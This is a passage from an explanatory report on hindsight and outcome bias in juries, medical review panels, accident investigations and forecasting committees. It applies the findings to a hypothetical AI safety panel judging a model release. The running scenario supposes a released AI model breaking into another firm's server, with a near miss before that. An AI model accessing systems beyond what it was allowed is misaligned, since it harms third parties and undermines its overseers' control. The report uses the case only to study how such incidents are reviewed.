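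Under the decision scheme model, deliberation could greatly change the effect of hindsight even if it changed nobody's reasoning. In five-member panels that followed their majorities, the mock jurors' shift would grow from 22 points to 40, while the judges' would shrink from 10 to 8. The panels of judges would look far more resistant to hindsight, but only because few judges opposed the railroad to begin with. A company that compared a strict review board with a lenient one could likewise mistake the lenient board's steadier verdicts for better judgment.

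Lempert also pointed out that Exxon had helped pay for the research. The company was facing a $5 billion punitive award over the Exxon Valdez spill and stood to gain if juries lost the power to make such awards. Lempert said it would be a mistake to dismiss the work for this reason, and he praised Hastie for sharing unpublished data with a critic. His main worry was that Exxon would promote the findings to courts and politicians before other researchers had checked them carefully. He added in a footnote that a sponsor can distort the overall picture by choosing which questions to fund, even if the research is sound. The funding is a good reason to check the experiment, but the faults in its materials would be just as serious with another sponsor.

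### Other evidence on judges

*Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* (Viscusi, 2001) compared state judges with almost 500 jury-eligible people on a series of accident cases. The judges had fewer mistaken beliefs about risk and were less inclined to demand zero risk. This supports the idea that experience helps people reason about risk, but it does not show that judges can ignore an outcome. Hastie and Viscusi's reply cites a 2001 study of judges by Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich as further support.

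In real trials, judges and juries mostly agree. Peters reports a study in which they agreed on 79% of personal injury cases, with the disagreements split almost evenly between the two sides. This is reassuring about juries' general competence, but it is weak evidence on hindsight bias, because the judge and the jury both knew about the injury and could share the same bias.

The judges in the railroad study included members of state appeal and supreme courts, who normally decide cases as a bench. Such a bench is one of the closest legal equivalents to an expert safety panel. An experiment could have the same judges assess a case, with or without its outcome, first alone and then as a bench, but none of these studies did this.

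### Juries that deliberated

*Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) found 206 studies of juries that deliberated, 136 of them with mock juries. One of the best-supported findings, from interviews with jurors from 225 real trials, is that the verdict most jurors favored on the first ballot became the jury's verdict more than 90% of the time. A majority scheme is therefore a good first approximation of how juries decide, and it should amplify a bias in balanced cases and dampen it in one-sided ones.

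Kerr, Niedermeier and Kaplan (1999), in *Bias in Jurors vs Bias in Juries*, tested this prediction directly. They used prejudicial pretrial publicity as the biasing information and wrote two versions of the case, one with a moderate conviction rate and one with an extreme rate. The publicity swayed juries more than individual jurors in the moderate version and less in the extreme one. This result supported the model and revised Kaplan's own view, since his earlier work with Miller had suggested that juries are generally less biased than jurors.

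Jurors ought to ignore both publicity and a known outcome. They can usually recognise that they shouldn't mention publicity, but they can't avoid mentioning the accident because it is the reason for the trial. Kaplan argued that deliberation dilutes bias by filling the discussion with proper evidence, but this seems less likely to work when the biasing fact is also the main topic. The test with publicity may therefore make deliberation look safer than it would be with hindsight.

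The mock juries of Schkade and colleagues, whose discussions made severity ratings more extreme, also set dollar awards. Deliberation made these awards more erratic and systematically higher than the amount the jury's median member had favored beforehand. Schkade and colleagues attribute the increase to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for a higher award persuade people more easily than arguments for a lower one.

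Every jury knew that harm had occurred, so this does not show that juries amplify hindsight bias. Deliberation might raise awards just as much whatever the outcome. The ratings are more worrying, because polarization would widen the gap between panels that know the outcome and panels that don't if they started on opposite halves of the scale. An open-ended penalty, such as the number of weeks to withdraw a model, might behave more like the dollar awards.

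Greene (2009), in *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials*, reports that mock jurors used the severity of an injury when deciding liability, although it should have affected only compensation. Peters also cites evidence that juries find for defendants more often in split trials, where they hear about the damages only after deciding liability. These findings conflict with the railroad experiment, in which a hundredfold difference in damage had no effect. The juries in split trials deliberated as groups, but they still knew that somebody had been injured.

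No published experiment appears to have given deliberating juries the same case with and without its outcome and compared them with lone jurors. The drawbridge case would suit such an experiment. If five-member juries followed their majorities, researchers would need about 130 juries and 130 lone jurors in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is roughly 1,600 people, about half the number in Schkade and colleagues' study.

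### How far juries resemble safety panels

Jurors are lay people, while safety panels usually include experts. Expertise may help members estimate a risk, but it doesn't necessarily make them more forgiving. Peters describes a study by Liang in which anesthesiologists reviewed 12 cases based on real malpractice trials. They disagreed substantially with the jury in five cases, and in four of those they thought the care was inappropriate but the jury had cleared the doctor. Both groups knew how the patients had fared, and the juries might have been too lenient or the anesthesiologists too strict.

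A jury also sees only one case. Members of a standing panel can build a record of releases, including uneventful ones, and use it to judge how unusual the March log was. But if the company shows them only failures, they can come to treat every oddity as a warning.

A trial gives the defendant a lawyer to present the other side, which a safety panel may not do. In the drawbridge experiment, the defense called witnesses who said a flood was unlikely, but the bias was still large. Lempert thought a full trial might reduce the bias by immersing jurors in the situation before the accident. If the July panel hears from an investigator who has spent weeks tracing the cause of the break-in, but from nobody who can explain the March decision, it has even less protection against the bias than the Stanford students had.

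Juries assign blame, so they must judge a decision by what could be known when it was made. This makes the mock trials a good guide to how a panel might treat the March team, but a poor guide to how it would estimate the model's present danger, since the break-in is proper evidence for that estimate. A panel that covers both questions in one report may let its higher estimate of present danger influence its verdict on the team.

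Jurors may also be more independent than employees on a safety panel. Peters cites experiments in which people reasoned more carefully when they had to justify themselves to an audience whose views they didn't know. When they knew the audience's views, they tended to shift towards those views. Jurors usually don't know what the judge thinks, but employees on a safety panel often know which finding would please their managers.

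Finally, many juries must be unanimous. Hastie, Penrod and Pennington found that juries under this rule deliberated longer, corrected more errors and heard more from members in the minority, and that large early majorities prevailed less often. A panel that can decide by majority is under less pressure to listen to the minority. But if a unanimous panel treats disagreement as a reason to find a release unsafe, one member can determine the result. Criminal juries tend to lean towards acquittal. In one experiment that Devine and colleagues summarise, two-thirds majorities for acquittal prevailed much more often than two-thirds majorities for conviction. After an AI incident, doubt may instead favour the members who want to condemn the release.

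## Professional panels that review accidents and near misses

Doctors, engineers and accident investigators often review mistakes made in their own field. They know the work far better than jurors do, which might help them judge a decision on its merits. Medical researchers have tested this by showing doctors the same care with different patient outcomes.

### The same care with different endings

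In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which an anesthetic had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists whether the care was appropriate. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

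Later writers sometimes call these reviewers a panel, but each rated the cases alone. Like the heart-operation studies, the experiment included no version of the cases that left out the outcome.

Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, sent four emergency cases to 191 Dutch doctors. The doctors read versions with a good outcome, a bad outcome or no outcome. For three of the cases, the table shows the share of doctors who rated the care as adequate.

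| Case, with the researchers' own grading of the care | Good outcome | No outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good care) | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Trauma (below average) | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain (poor care) | 24% | 8% | 5% |

Bad outcomes lowered ratings most when the care was good, and good outcomes raised them most when the care was poor. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since a rating of 8% has little room to fall, but it suggests that good outcomes distort reviews too. Bad outcomes also raised the doctors' estimates of how likely a bad outcome had been by 11 to 18 points, so hindsight bias may explain some of the harsher ratings.

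These doctors also answered alone. If panels of five drawn from them decided by majority vote, the gap between good and bad outcomes would grow from 44 points to about 60 in the abdominal case and shrink from 19 to about 9 in the chest pain case.

In the fourth case, a headache that the researchers graded as excellently managed, the outcome made no difference. Plaum and colleagues suggest that judgments of excellent care may be less prone to outcome bias, and that the doctors all recognised the bad outcome as rare. Banham-Hall and Stevens had studied 93 British clinicians and found a marked effect in a headache case and a swollen leg case but none in a chest pain case, according to *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine* (2019) on the emergency-medicine blog St Emlyn's. Nobody can yet predict which cases will show the effect.

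The outcome of a case can also decide whether a trainee passes. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, asked 62 supervisors to grade trainee doctors on six written cases. In one case, a trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The patient recovered in one version, and in the other the patient did have a clot and got worse. Across the six cases, the average grade was 6.26 after good outcomes, above the Dutch pass mark of 6, and 5.25 after bad ones.

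After grading each trainee, the supervisors wrote feedback and then graded again. The second grades were no less biased, so reflecting on their reasons did not help. About 97% of the feedback concerned how the trainee had reached the diagnosis rather than how the patient had fared. A manager who read it would probably think the supervisors had judged only the reasoning. Likewise, the July panel could write a report entirely about the March tests even if it had reached its verdict because of the break-in.

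### Whether experience protects reviewers

In a clinicopathologic conference, doctors try to diagnose a difficult case before hearing the correct answer. Dawson, Arkes and colleagues (1988), in *Hindsight bias*, studied 160 physicians and trainees at four of these conferences. Half of the audience rated five possible diagnoses before the answer was announced. The other half rated them afterward, giving the ratings they thought they would have given beforehand. In the first group, 30% gave the correct diagnosis their highest rating, compared with 50% in the second.

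The less experienced physicians showed hindsight bias consistently, but the more experienced ones showed it only on easier cases. Perhaps experienced physicians remember missing hard diagnoses themselves, so they don't imagine they would have caught the one being presented. The evidence for this difference is thin, though, because dividing 160 people among four conferences, two conditions and two levels of experience leaves about ten in each group. Neither Banham-Hall and Stevens nor Plaum and colleagues found that experience made a difference.

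Specialist training may make reviewers more lenient without making them less biased. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, gave 212 people, including 41 experts in patient safety, three hospital incidents to read, each with an investigation's findings about what had contributed to it. For each participant, one incident ended in little or no harm, one in severe harm and one in death, and the researchers varied which incident had which ending.

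| Group | Chose a punitive recommendation after little or no harm | Chose one after a death |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25% | 34% |
| Healthcare staff | 13% | 25% |
| Patient safety experts | 15% | 24% |

Lea and colleagues conclude that expertise may reduce the bias. The experts held staff less responsible overall than the other groups did, and chose fewer punishments than the public. But a death raised the experts' use of punishment by 10 points, a difference of four people, compared with 9 points for the public. A company that puts safety specialists on its panel may get milder findings that depend just as much on the outcome.

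### Agreement within a panel and between panels

Hospitals often ask reviewers to discuss a case because doctors who read the same record disagree so much. Discussion might correct oversights, or it might only make the panel's members agree more with each other. To find out which, researchers need several panels to review the same record. If all five members of one panel call an AI release unsafe and all five members of another call it safe, each panel is unanimous, but the finding depends entirely on which panel the company convened.

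One experiment measured both kinds of agreement. Thirteen board-certified physicians reviewed the records of 95 hospital patients who had suffered severe problems such as kidney failure or digoxin poisoning. They first judged alone how far medical care had caused each problem and how good the care had been, then discussed the record with a partner and rated it again. The table shows the reliability of their ratings, where 1 means that all the variation in ratings comes from differences between the records and 0 means that none of it does.

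| What the physicians judged | Same pair, before discussion | Same pair, after | Different pairs, before | Different pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether care caused the problem | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Quality of care | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

After two reviewers discussed a record, they agreed much more with each other but barely more with other pairs. Even before discussing a record, partners had agreed more with each other than with reviewers outside the pair, apparently because working together had given them similar habits. A standing safety board could develop such habits over a year of meetings and mistake them for a shared standard.

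The discussion may have done less for reliability than averaging the partners' first ratings would have. Averaging would have given a reliability between pairs of about 0.49 for cause and 0.21 for quality, assuming that all the ratings were equally spread out, compared with 0.40 and 0.17 after discussion. These differences are small and, with only 13 physicians, could be chance. Even so, the discussion was a poor use of an hour if it did no better than averaging.

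In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anesthesiologists reviewed 48 reports and agreed more than chance would explain about whether the care was appropriate and whether someone had made an error. The experiment did not measure hindsight or outcome bias, because every reviewer knew that the patient had come to harm. High agreement would not have ruled out either bias, since the reviewers could all have shared it.

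*Peer review of the quality of care* suggests why outcomes influence reviewers so strongly. Reviewers agreed more about how patients had fared than about how well clinicians had managed them. Five measures of outcome had a reliability above 0.40, and no measure of the care itself did. A panel that has trouble judging the March tests may therefore rely on the break-in instead, because nobody disagrees about it.

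Larger meetings don't necessarily settle these disagreements. *Anonymous group peer review in surgery morbidity and mortality conference* reports on 22 cases that surgeons discussed at their hospital's regular meetings about complications and deaths. About 49 people rated each case, and on average half of them saw a problem with the quality of care. Opinions remained widely split after the discussion. Te (2022), in *Mortality case note review use for hospital care quality improvement*, tried to explain reviewers' disagreement by their attitudes and backgrounds and by the patients' characteristics, but much of it remained unexplained.

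### Doctors who heard the ending halfway through

Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, came closer to observing a panel at work. They gave focus groups of doctors in England and Wales a psychiatric case based on a real homicide investigation. Each group first discussed the patient's risk without knowing the outcome. Halfway through, the researchers told the group that the patient had killed someone, died by suicide, or been involved in no incident.

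The doctors still favored the same treatment plan after learning the outcome, but they described the case differently. After hearing of a homicide, they picked out passages about danger to others that they had paid less attention to before. After hearing that nothing had happened, they thought much more highly of the original plan. Groups also built stories to explain whichever outcome they had heard, as causal model theory predicts.

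These results are preliminary. The study was small (*n* = 10), and the researchers analysed themes in the conversation without measuring the size of the shift. The study used three endings, and a longer discussion alone would not explain why groups with different endings changed in different ways. But no doctors did the exercise alone, so the study can't show whether group discussion made the shift larger or smaller.

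Research on professionals shows fairly convincingly that experts are susceptible to hindsight and outcome bias, but it rarely compares experts working alone with panels reviewing the same case. Lea and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that a team might reduce outcome bias or add problems of its own. They also point out that when a hospital says a team investigated an incident, one person has often done most of the analysis. Such a review is closer to an individual's than to a panel's.

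### Near misses that look like successes

Experts can also be too lenient when luck prevents harm. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a failure or a near miss. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, partly by luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and very differently after a failure.

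In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether the near miss had taught them that the danger was small, but their analysis suggests that participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. The riskier choices are therefore hard to defend as learning from evidence.

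Often a near miss should raise the estimate instead. Suppose the model had entered the other firm's server in June but happened to find nothing it could damage. Say 60% of high-risk models have a near miss like this in their first three months, compared with 10% of low-risk ones, and the March evidence left a 10% chance that the model was high-risk. The near miss raises that chance to 40%. A panel that records June as "no incident" and treats it as a month without a near miss would lower it to about 5%.

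How people describe a near miss seems to affect how they respond to later hazards. In *Close encounters*, Dillon distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people see as disasters the system avoided, from "vulnerable" ones, which they see as disasters that almost happened. People who see a near miss as resilient take fewer precautions against the next hazard. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin similarly found in a 2012 paper that people underestimate later danger when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Schneier reproduces that paper's abstract in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015).

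Nobody seems to have tested panels that include both kinds of people. Dillon calls research on groups a logical next step and asks which view a group would adopt. If three members of the July panel initially thought the safeguards had worked and two thought the company had been lucky, a majority vote would favor the reassuring view, while a rule that let any member raise an alarm would favor the view that the company had been lucky.

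Many near misses never reach a panel. Participants in a study by Lea and colleagues rated the importance of investigating at 4.09 out of 5 after little or no harm and 4.73 after a death, although the events leading up to the outcome were identical and there was just as much to learn from either case.

### Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, after rubber O-rings in a booster rocket failed to seal a joint in cold weather. Earlier flights had damaged O-rings, but every crew had returned safely. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, compared NASA's confidence to that of someone playing Russian roulette who takes comfort from surviving the first shot.

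NASA lost Columbia and another crew of seven in 2003, after insulating foam struck the shuttle's wing during launch. Foam had come off in the same way on at least seven earlier launches, according to Hayadan's *What your company can learn from NASA tragedies*. As Engineers Ireland describes it, each safe return made engineers and managers more comfortable with debris strikes, until they saw the strikes as evidence that a catastrophe was unlikely. Seven safe returns are weak evidence of that, because even if each loss of foam had a 10% chance of destroying the shuttle, there would be a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of all seven returning safely.

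Hayadan also reports Peter Madsen's research on how NASA recorded near misses. Staff logged more of them when leaders stressed safety, and the shuttle Columbia took off when the reported rate was near its lowest. A drop in reported near misses can mean that people have stopped reporting them.

Some of NASA's experts did not take past success as proof of safety. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. Their managers overruled them after a private discussion. The engineers had trouble proving their case partly because the debate focused on flights with O-ring damage, which had taken place in both cool and warm weather. When the commission added the undamaged flights, it found that all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. The missing evidence was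 in the cases where nothing had gone wrong, as in the example of the 827 trouble-free AI releases.

But the commission had the advantage of already suspecting the cold. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the warning signs had looked weak, mixed or routine at the time. In her account, NASA's staff mostly followed the rules as they came to accept one small departure after another. She called this the normalisation of deviance. Charles Perrow, another sociologist, objected that this explanation understated senior managers' power to push the launch through.

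The claim that NASA's experts misread a run of good luck comes largely from investigators who knew that disaster had followed. The claim is probably still right, because Dillon and Tinsley found the same tendency in experiments where the researchers set the outcome themselves. But neither disaster shows whether meeting as a group made the error worse, since nobody knows what the same people would have decided alone.

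### Investigating causes without assigning blame

Air accident investigators try to avoid some of these problems by leaving blame to others. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The US National Transportation Safety Board has five seats, and its members vote on the probable cause of an accident. Federal law bars people from using the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

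This separation should limit outcome bias, because the board does not have to rate anyone's decision. It may be less effective against hindsight bias, because the board still has to find a cause, and a causal explanation can strengthen that bias.

There is little evidence on whether the separation works. Participants in Lea and colleagues' experiment had read about the factors that contributed to each incident, and they still held staff more responsible when the patient died. A neutral account of causes may therefore do less than hoped to prevent outcome bias, though the researchers asked directly about responsibility, which an air accident board would not do. *Complexity in simulation-based education* notes that safety experts often cite hindsight bias as an obstacle when they analyse accident investigations, so they evidently don't consider the problem solved.

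Another advantage of aviation is that it counts a wide range of events as near misses. Georgetown University reports that the international definition includes any occurrence short of an accident that "affected or could have affected the safety of operation". Investigators who study these events can see how often a supposed warning sign was not followed by an accident. PSNet, an American patient-safety site, recommends withholding the outcome from an independent panel, but crash investigators usually can't avoid knowing it because they have to examine the wreckage.

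An exercise for Israeli intelligence cadets avoids hindsight bias by disguising the case. Israelis widely regard the surprise attack that began the 1973 Yom Kippur War as a gross intelligence failure, because the warning signs now seem plain. Gordon (2014), in *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field*, describes how cadets receive intelligence reports similar to those from 1973, altered to hide their origin, and estimate the likelihood of an attack. Year after year, they fail to predict the war. Gordon suggests that the war may not have been foreseeable from the information available at the time.

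The exercise includes a foresight condition, which most inquiries lack, but it is not a controlled experiment. Gordon heard about it from colleagues who had served in Israeli intelligence and gives no figures. The cadets were also beginners, so experienced analysts might have done better.

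## Forecasting committees

Most of the reviewers described so far learned the outcome first and then had to work out how the risk had looked without it. Forecasters write down a dated probability before they know the outcome. If the five members of the July panel had done this in March, nobody would now have to argue about what they had thought. It would still be hard to judge from a single break-in whether their estimates had been any good.

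### Four ways to combine forecasts

Suppose the members' March estimates of the chance of a serious incident by July were 5%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 40%. The simplest ways to combine them are the average, 14%, and the median, 10%, which is less sensitive to the one high estimate. Averaging cancels independent errors but leaves any shared bias. As Bang and Frith recount, Francis Galton collected the entries in a competition to guess the weight of an ox and found that their average was closer to the truth than the winning guess.

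The *Delphi method* adds feedback. Members send their estimates and reasons to a coordinator, who circulates them anonymously, and everyone then revises their estimates over one or more rounds. The member at 40% may have noticed a gap in the tests, and can explain it without contradicting a senior colleague in person.

In an *open discussion*, members talk and then settle on a figure. Bang and Frith argue that this works well in small groups with enough time, because people can examine the evidence behind an opinion instead of relying on how confidently someone states it. However, members may defer to early and senior speakers, which Delphi's anonymity should limit.

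In a *prediction market*, members trade contracts that pay $1 if the event happens, and the price is the group's forecast. At 14 cents, the member who thinks the chance is 40% would buy and push the price up, while those who think it is 5% would sell. With only five traders, there would be very little trading.

Kerr and Tindale (2011), in *Group-based forecasting*, analysed these four methods using the decision scheme model. In their simulations, a group's accuracy depended on its size, its members' accuracy, the distribution of their forecasts, and whether they shared a way of understanding the problem. They concluded that the features of the problem should determine whether to rely on a group and which method to use. For example, if all five reviewers think of an incident as a chatbot giving bad medical advice, combining their estimates by any method will do little to warn them of a break-in.

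### How much groups improve forecasts

The Good Judgment Project, the best-known test of forecasting teams, competed in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes the project's fourth season, in which about 1,850 people forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. Some worked alone, while others were in teams of 13 whose members could share forecasts, reasons and messages.

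The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. Their version runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. In their statistical model, people working alone averaged about 0.373, and team members scored 0.028 lower, an improvement of roughly 8%. When the researchers averaged many people's forecasts, the advantage of teams grew to 0.080. Team members did not have to agree on a number, so this is better evidence that sharing information helps than that writing a joint finding does.

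Combining forecasts can help even more. In 2022, 169 experts and *superforecasters* (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) answered questions about threats to humanity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters on the 38 questions with known answers, but it did not beat a simple rule that extended existing trends.

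Delphi has a good record too. A 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than simple averages in 12 studies and less accurate in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one.

The evidence on markets is more mixed. Atanasov (2020) cites a 2017 experiment on *prediction polls*, in which forecasters state probabilities directly and an algorithm combines them. Giving more weight to forecasters with better records made the polls more accurate. Market prices were more accurate than a plain average of the poll forecasts, but less accurate than the polls once the algorithm applied these weights and other corrections.

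A larger group doesn't always forecast better. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs did about as well as ten professional human forecasters, trailing by 0.26 points per question. A team of all 274 programs trailed by 12.08.

None of these comparisons measured hindsight bias, since everyone made their forecasts before the event. The groups had less forecasting error, but their members might still be as susceptible as anyone else to the influence of a known outcome when looking back.

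### Remembering a forecast

Experts can badly misremember their own forecasts. In 1988, Philip Tetlock asked experts how likely the Soviet Communist Party was to lose its monopoly on power within five years. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he asked them to recall their answers. On average, they remembered a figure 31 percentage points higher than the one they had given (Tetlock and Gardner, *Superforecasting*, 2015).

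Looking up a written forecast corrects this, but it can't show what the forecaster meant. If a March entry reads "serious incident: 10%", the July panel may argue about whether a break-in that damaged nothing counts. Even professionals make mistakes with questions. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its report on a new panel of AI experts after readers found an error in how it had framed one question, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. A useful record therefore includes the exact question and the evidence behind the answer as well as the number.

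### Why one incident can reward the worse forecaster

Suppose the true risk of an incident was 10%, and one board member forecast 10% while another forecast 30%. The simpler version of the Brier score for a yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This version runs from 0 to 1, while the one Chang and colleagues used runs from 0 to 2.

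| Forecast | Score if the incident happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

If *p* is the true risk and *f* is the forecast, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The first part comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The second part is the penalty for getting the risk wrong. This penalty is zero for the first member and 0.04 for the second, so the first member is the better forecaster. But if the incident happens, the second member gets a much better score. A panel that then praises the second member's foresight makes the same mistake as the students who rated a physician by whether the patient survived.

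More forecasts can correct this. Suppose each of the two members repeats their forecast for many releases, each with an independent 10% risk of an incident. The worse forecaster comes out ahead if more than 20% of the releases end in an incident, and the two tie at exactly 20%.

| Number of releases | Chance that the worse forecaster is ahead | Chance of a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 8% | 33% |
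| 10 | 7% | 19% |
| 20 | 4% | 9% |
| 50 | 1% | 2% |

A gap between 10% and 30% is large, and smaller errors take far longer to detect. A company would need about 400 releases, or 40 years at ten releases a year, to have a 95% chance of ranking a 10% forecaster above a 15% forecaster.

The calculation also assumes that the company scores every forecast. If it scores forecasts only after an incident, the 30% forecaster always scores better than the other forecaster, and someone who says 99% about every release beats them both. This is another form of the problem of unreviewed cases, and better records won't solve it if nobody reviews the records of uneventful releases.

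A forecast with a deadline can also score well while missing how soon the event will happen. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert saw a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026. A 60% forecast of something that happens gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, whether it happens in 2026 or 2039.

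*Group-based judgmental forecasting* (Wright and Rowe, 2011) concludes that people should judge group methods for forecasting several years ahead by other criteria as well as outcomes.

### Answering for results or for reasoning

Forecasters may behave differently if they expect someone to judge them afterwards. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe agencies that are blamed for unavoidable errors, both false alarms and missed attacks, and propose agreed measures of accuracy as a remedy. Many psychologists instead favored judging people on how they reached a decision, because answering for results seemed to make them anxious and less thoughtful.

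Chang and colleagues compared accountability for accuracy with accountability for process in the Good Judgment Project. They trained forecasters in the same methods and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group was accountable only for accuracy. The second was accountable for process. Half of its score came from activities such as updating forecasts and following news links, and half came from other forecasters' ratings of its written reasons. The third was accountable equally for accuracy and process. All three groups learned how the events had turned out.

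| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's averaged forecasts (0 to 2) | How often their written reasons led a reader to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

People held accountable for results were the most accurate, and their lead over the process group grew during the ten months. People held accountable for process wrote more persuasive explanations. When readers revised their forecasts, they moved closer to the truth 85% of the time, and their accuracy improved by similar amounts whichever group had written the explanation.

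In a separate comparison, forecasters who weren't accountable for anything scored 0.411, and those accountable for results scored 0.282. That difference is harder to interpret because the first group had no training and, according to Chang and colleagues, the participants weren't well matched. However, training made no detectable difference among forecasters who were accountable for results.

The tournament gave people many outcomes to learn from, so this result need not contradict the case against judging decisions by their outcomes. Accuracy scores arrived about three times a month, so good and bad luck had time to even out. A safety board that makes four decisions a year and sees one incident gets far less feedback. A related doctoral thesis, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), found that accountability generally did not improve performance on highly random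 or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse. Judging a board after a single AI incident could easily be both highly random and politically charged.

The process scores were also only one way to measure good reasoning, and counting clicks on news links is a fairly crude one. Chang and colleagues accept that better guidelines or more detailed feedback might have helped the process group. The experiment is a good argument for scoring forecasters over a long series of events, but a much weaker one against examining how a board reached a single decision.

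### When AI forecasts turned out wrong

AI progress has repeatedly surprised forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. It also improved faster than expected on three benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability). Across all four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave 24.6%.

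If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. They weren't independent, because faster progress in general would raise all four scores together. The results are therefore weaker evidence against the superforecasters than four independent misses would be, though still stronger than one miss.

A trial in biology suggested the opposite. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and the rest also had AI language models. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict how many novices would complete three core tasks.

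| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial's designers had also been too optimistic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that they had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%.

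Superforecasters gave lower forecasts than the specialists in both cases, which made them look like poor forecasters of AI benchmarks and good forecasters of laboratory work. Anyone who saw only one result would probably have drawn the wrong general lesson about whom to trust.

### Learning or overreaction?

Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

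The small fall in the forecasts seems about right, and looks more like modest learning than panic or complacency. The published percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other, so the difference between them has a margin of error of roughly 7.5 points. The trial was therefore strong evidence against the 15-point benefit that the median forecasts implied, but it could not rule out a small one. It also tested models from mid-2025, while the question was about 2028.

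Six of the 15 most accurate forecasters (40%) lowered their outbreak estimate, the same share as in the whole group, even though people who had predicted the trial well should have had less to learn from it. With 15 people this may be chance. But the forecasters had also seen one another's predictions, so some may have moved towards their colleagues instead of responding to the trial. The forecasts converged noticeably in the second survey, and Parry and colleagues suggest that both the trial and the shared predictions contributed.

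A better test would compare people's revisions with what they had said they would do. Forecasters in the same project said they would put the outbreak risk at 0.7% if a later trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without. If a trial finds this and the same forecasters jump to 5%, either they have overreacted or they have learned something that the question left out, and researchers could ask them which. In an earlier study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert also gave a conditional forecast, raising the estimated yearly risk of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI models had reached several stated abilities.

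Forecasters who use evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they should already have made it. A long series of changes in the same direction therefore suggests that a forecaster is responding too slowly, while frequent reversals suggest overreaction. Atanasov found that the most accurate forecasters in the geopolitical tournament revised often and by small amounts, while weaker ones tended to repeat their first figure or make rare, large changes.

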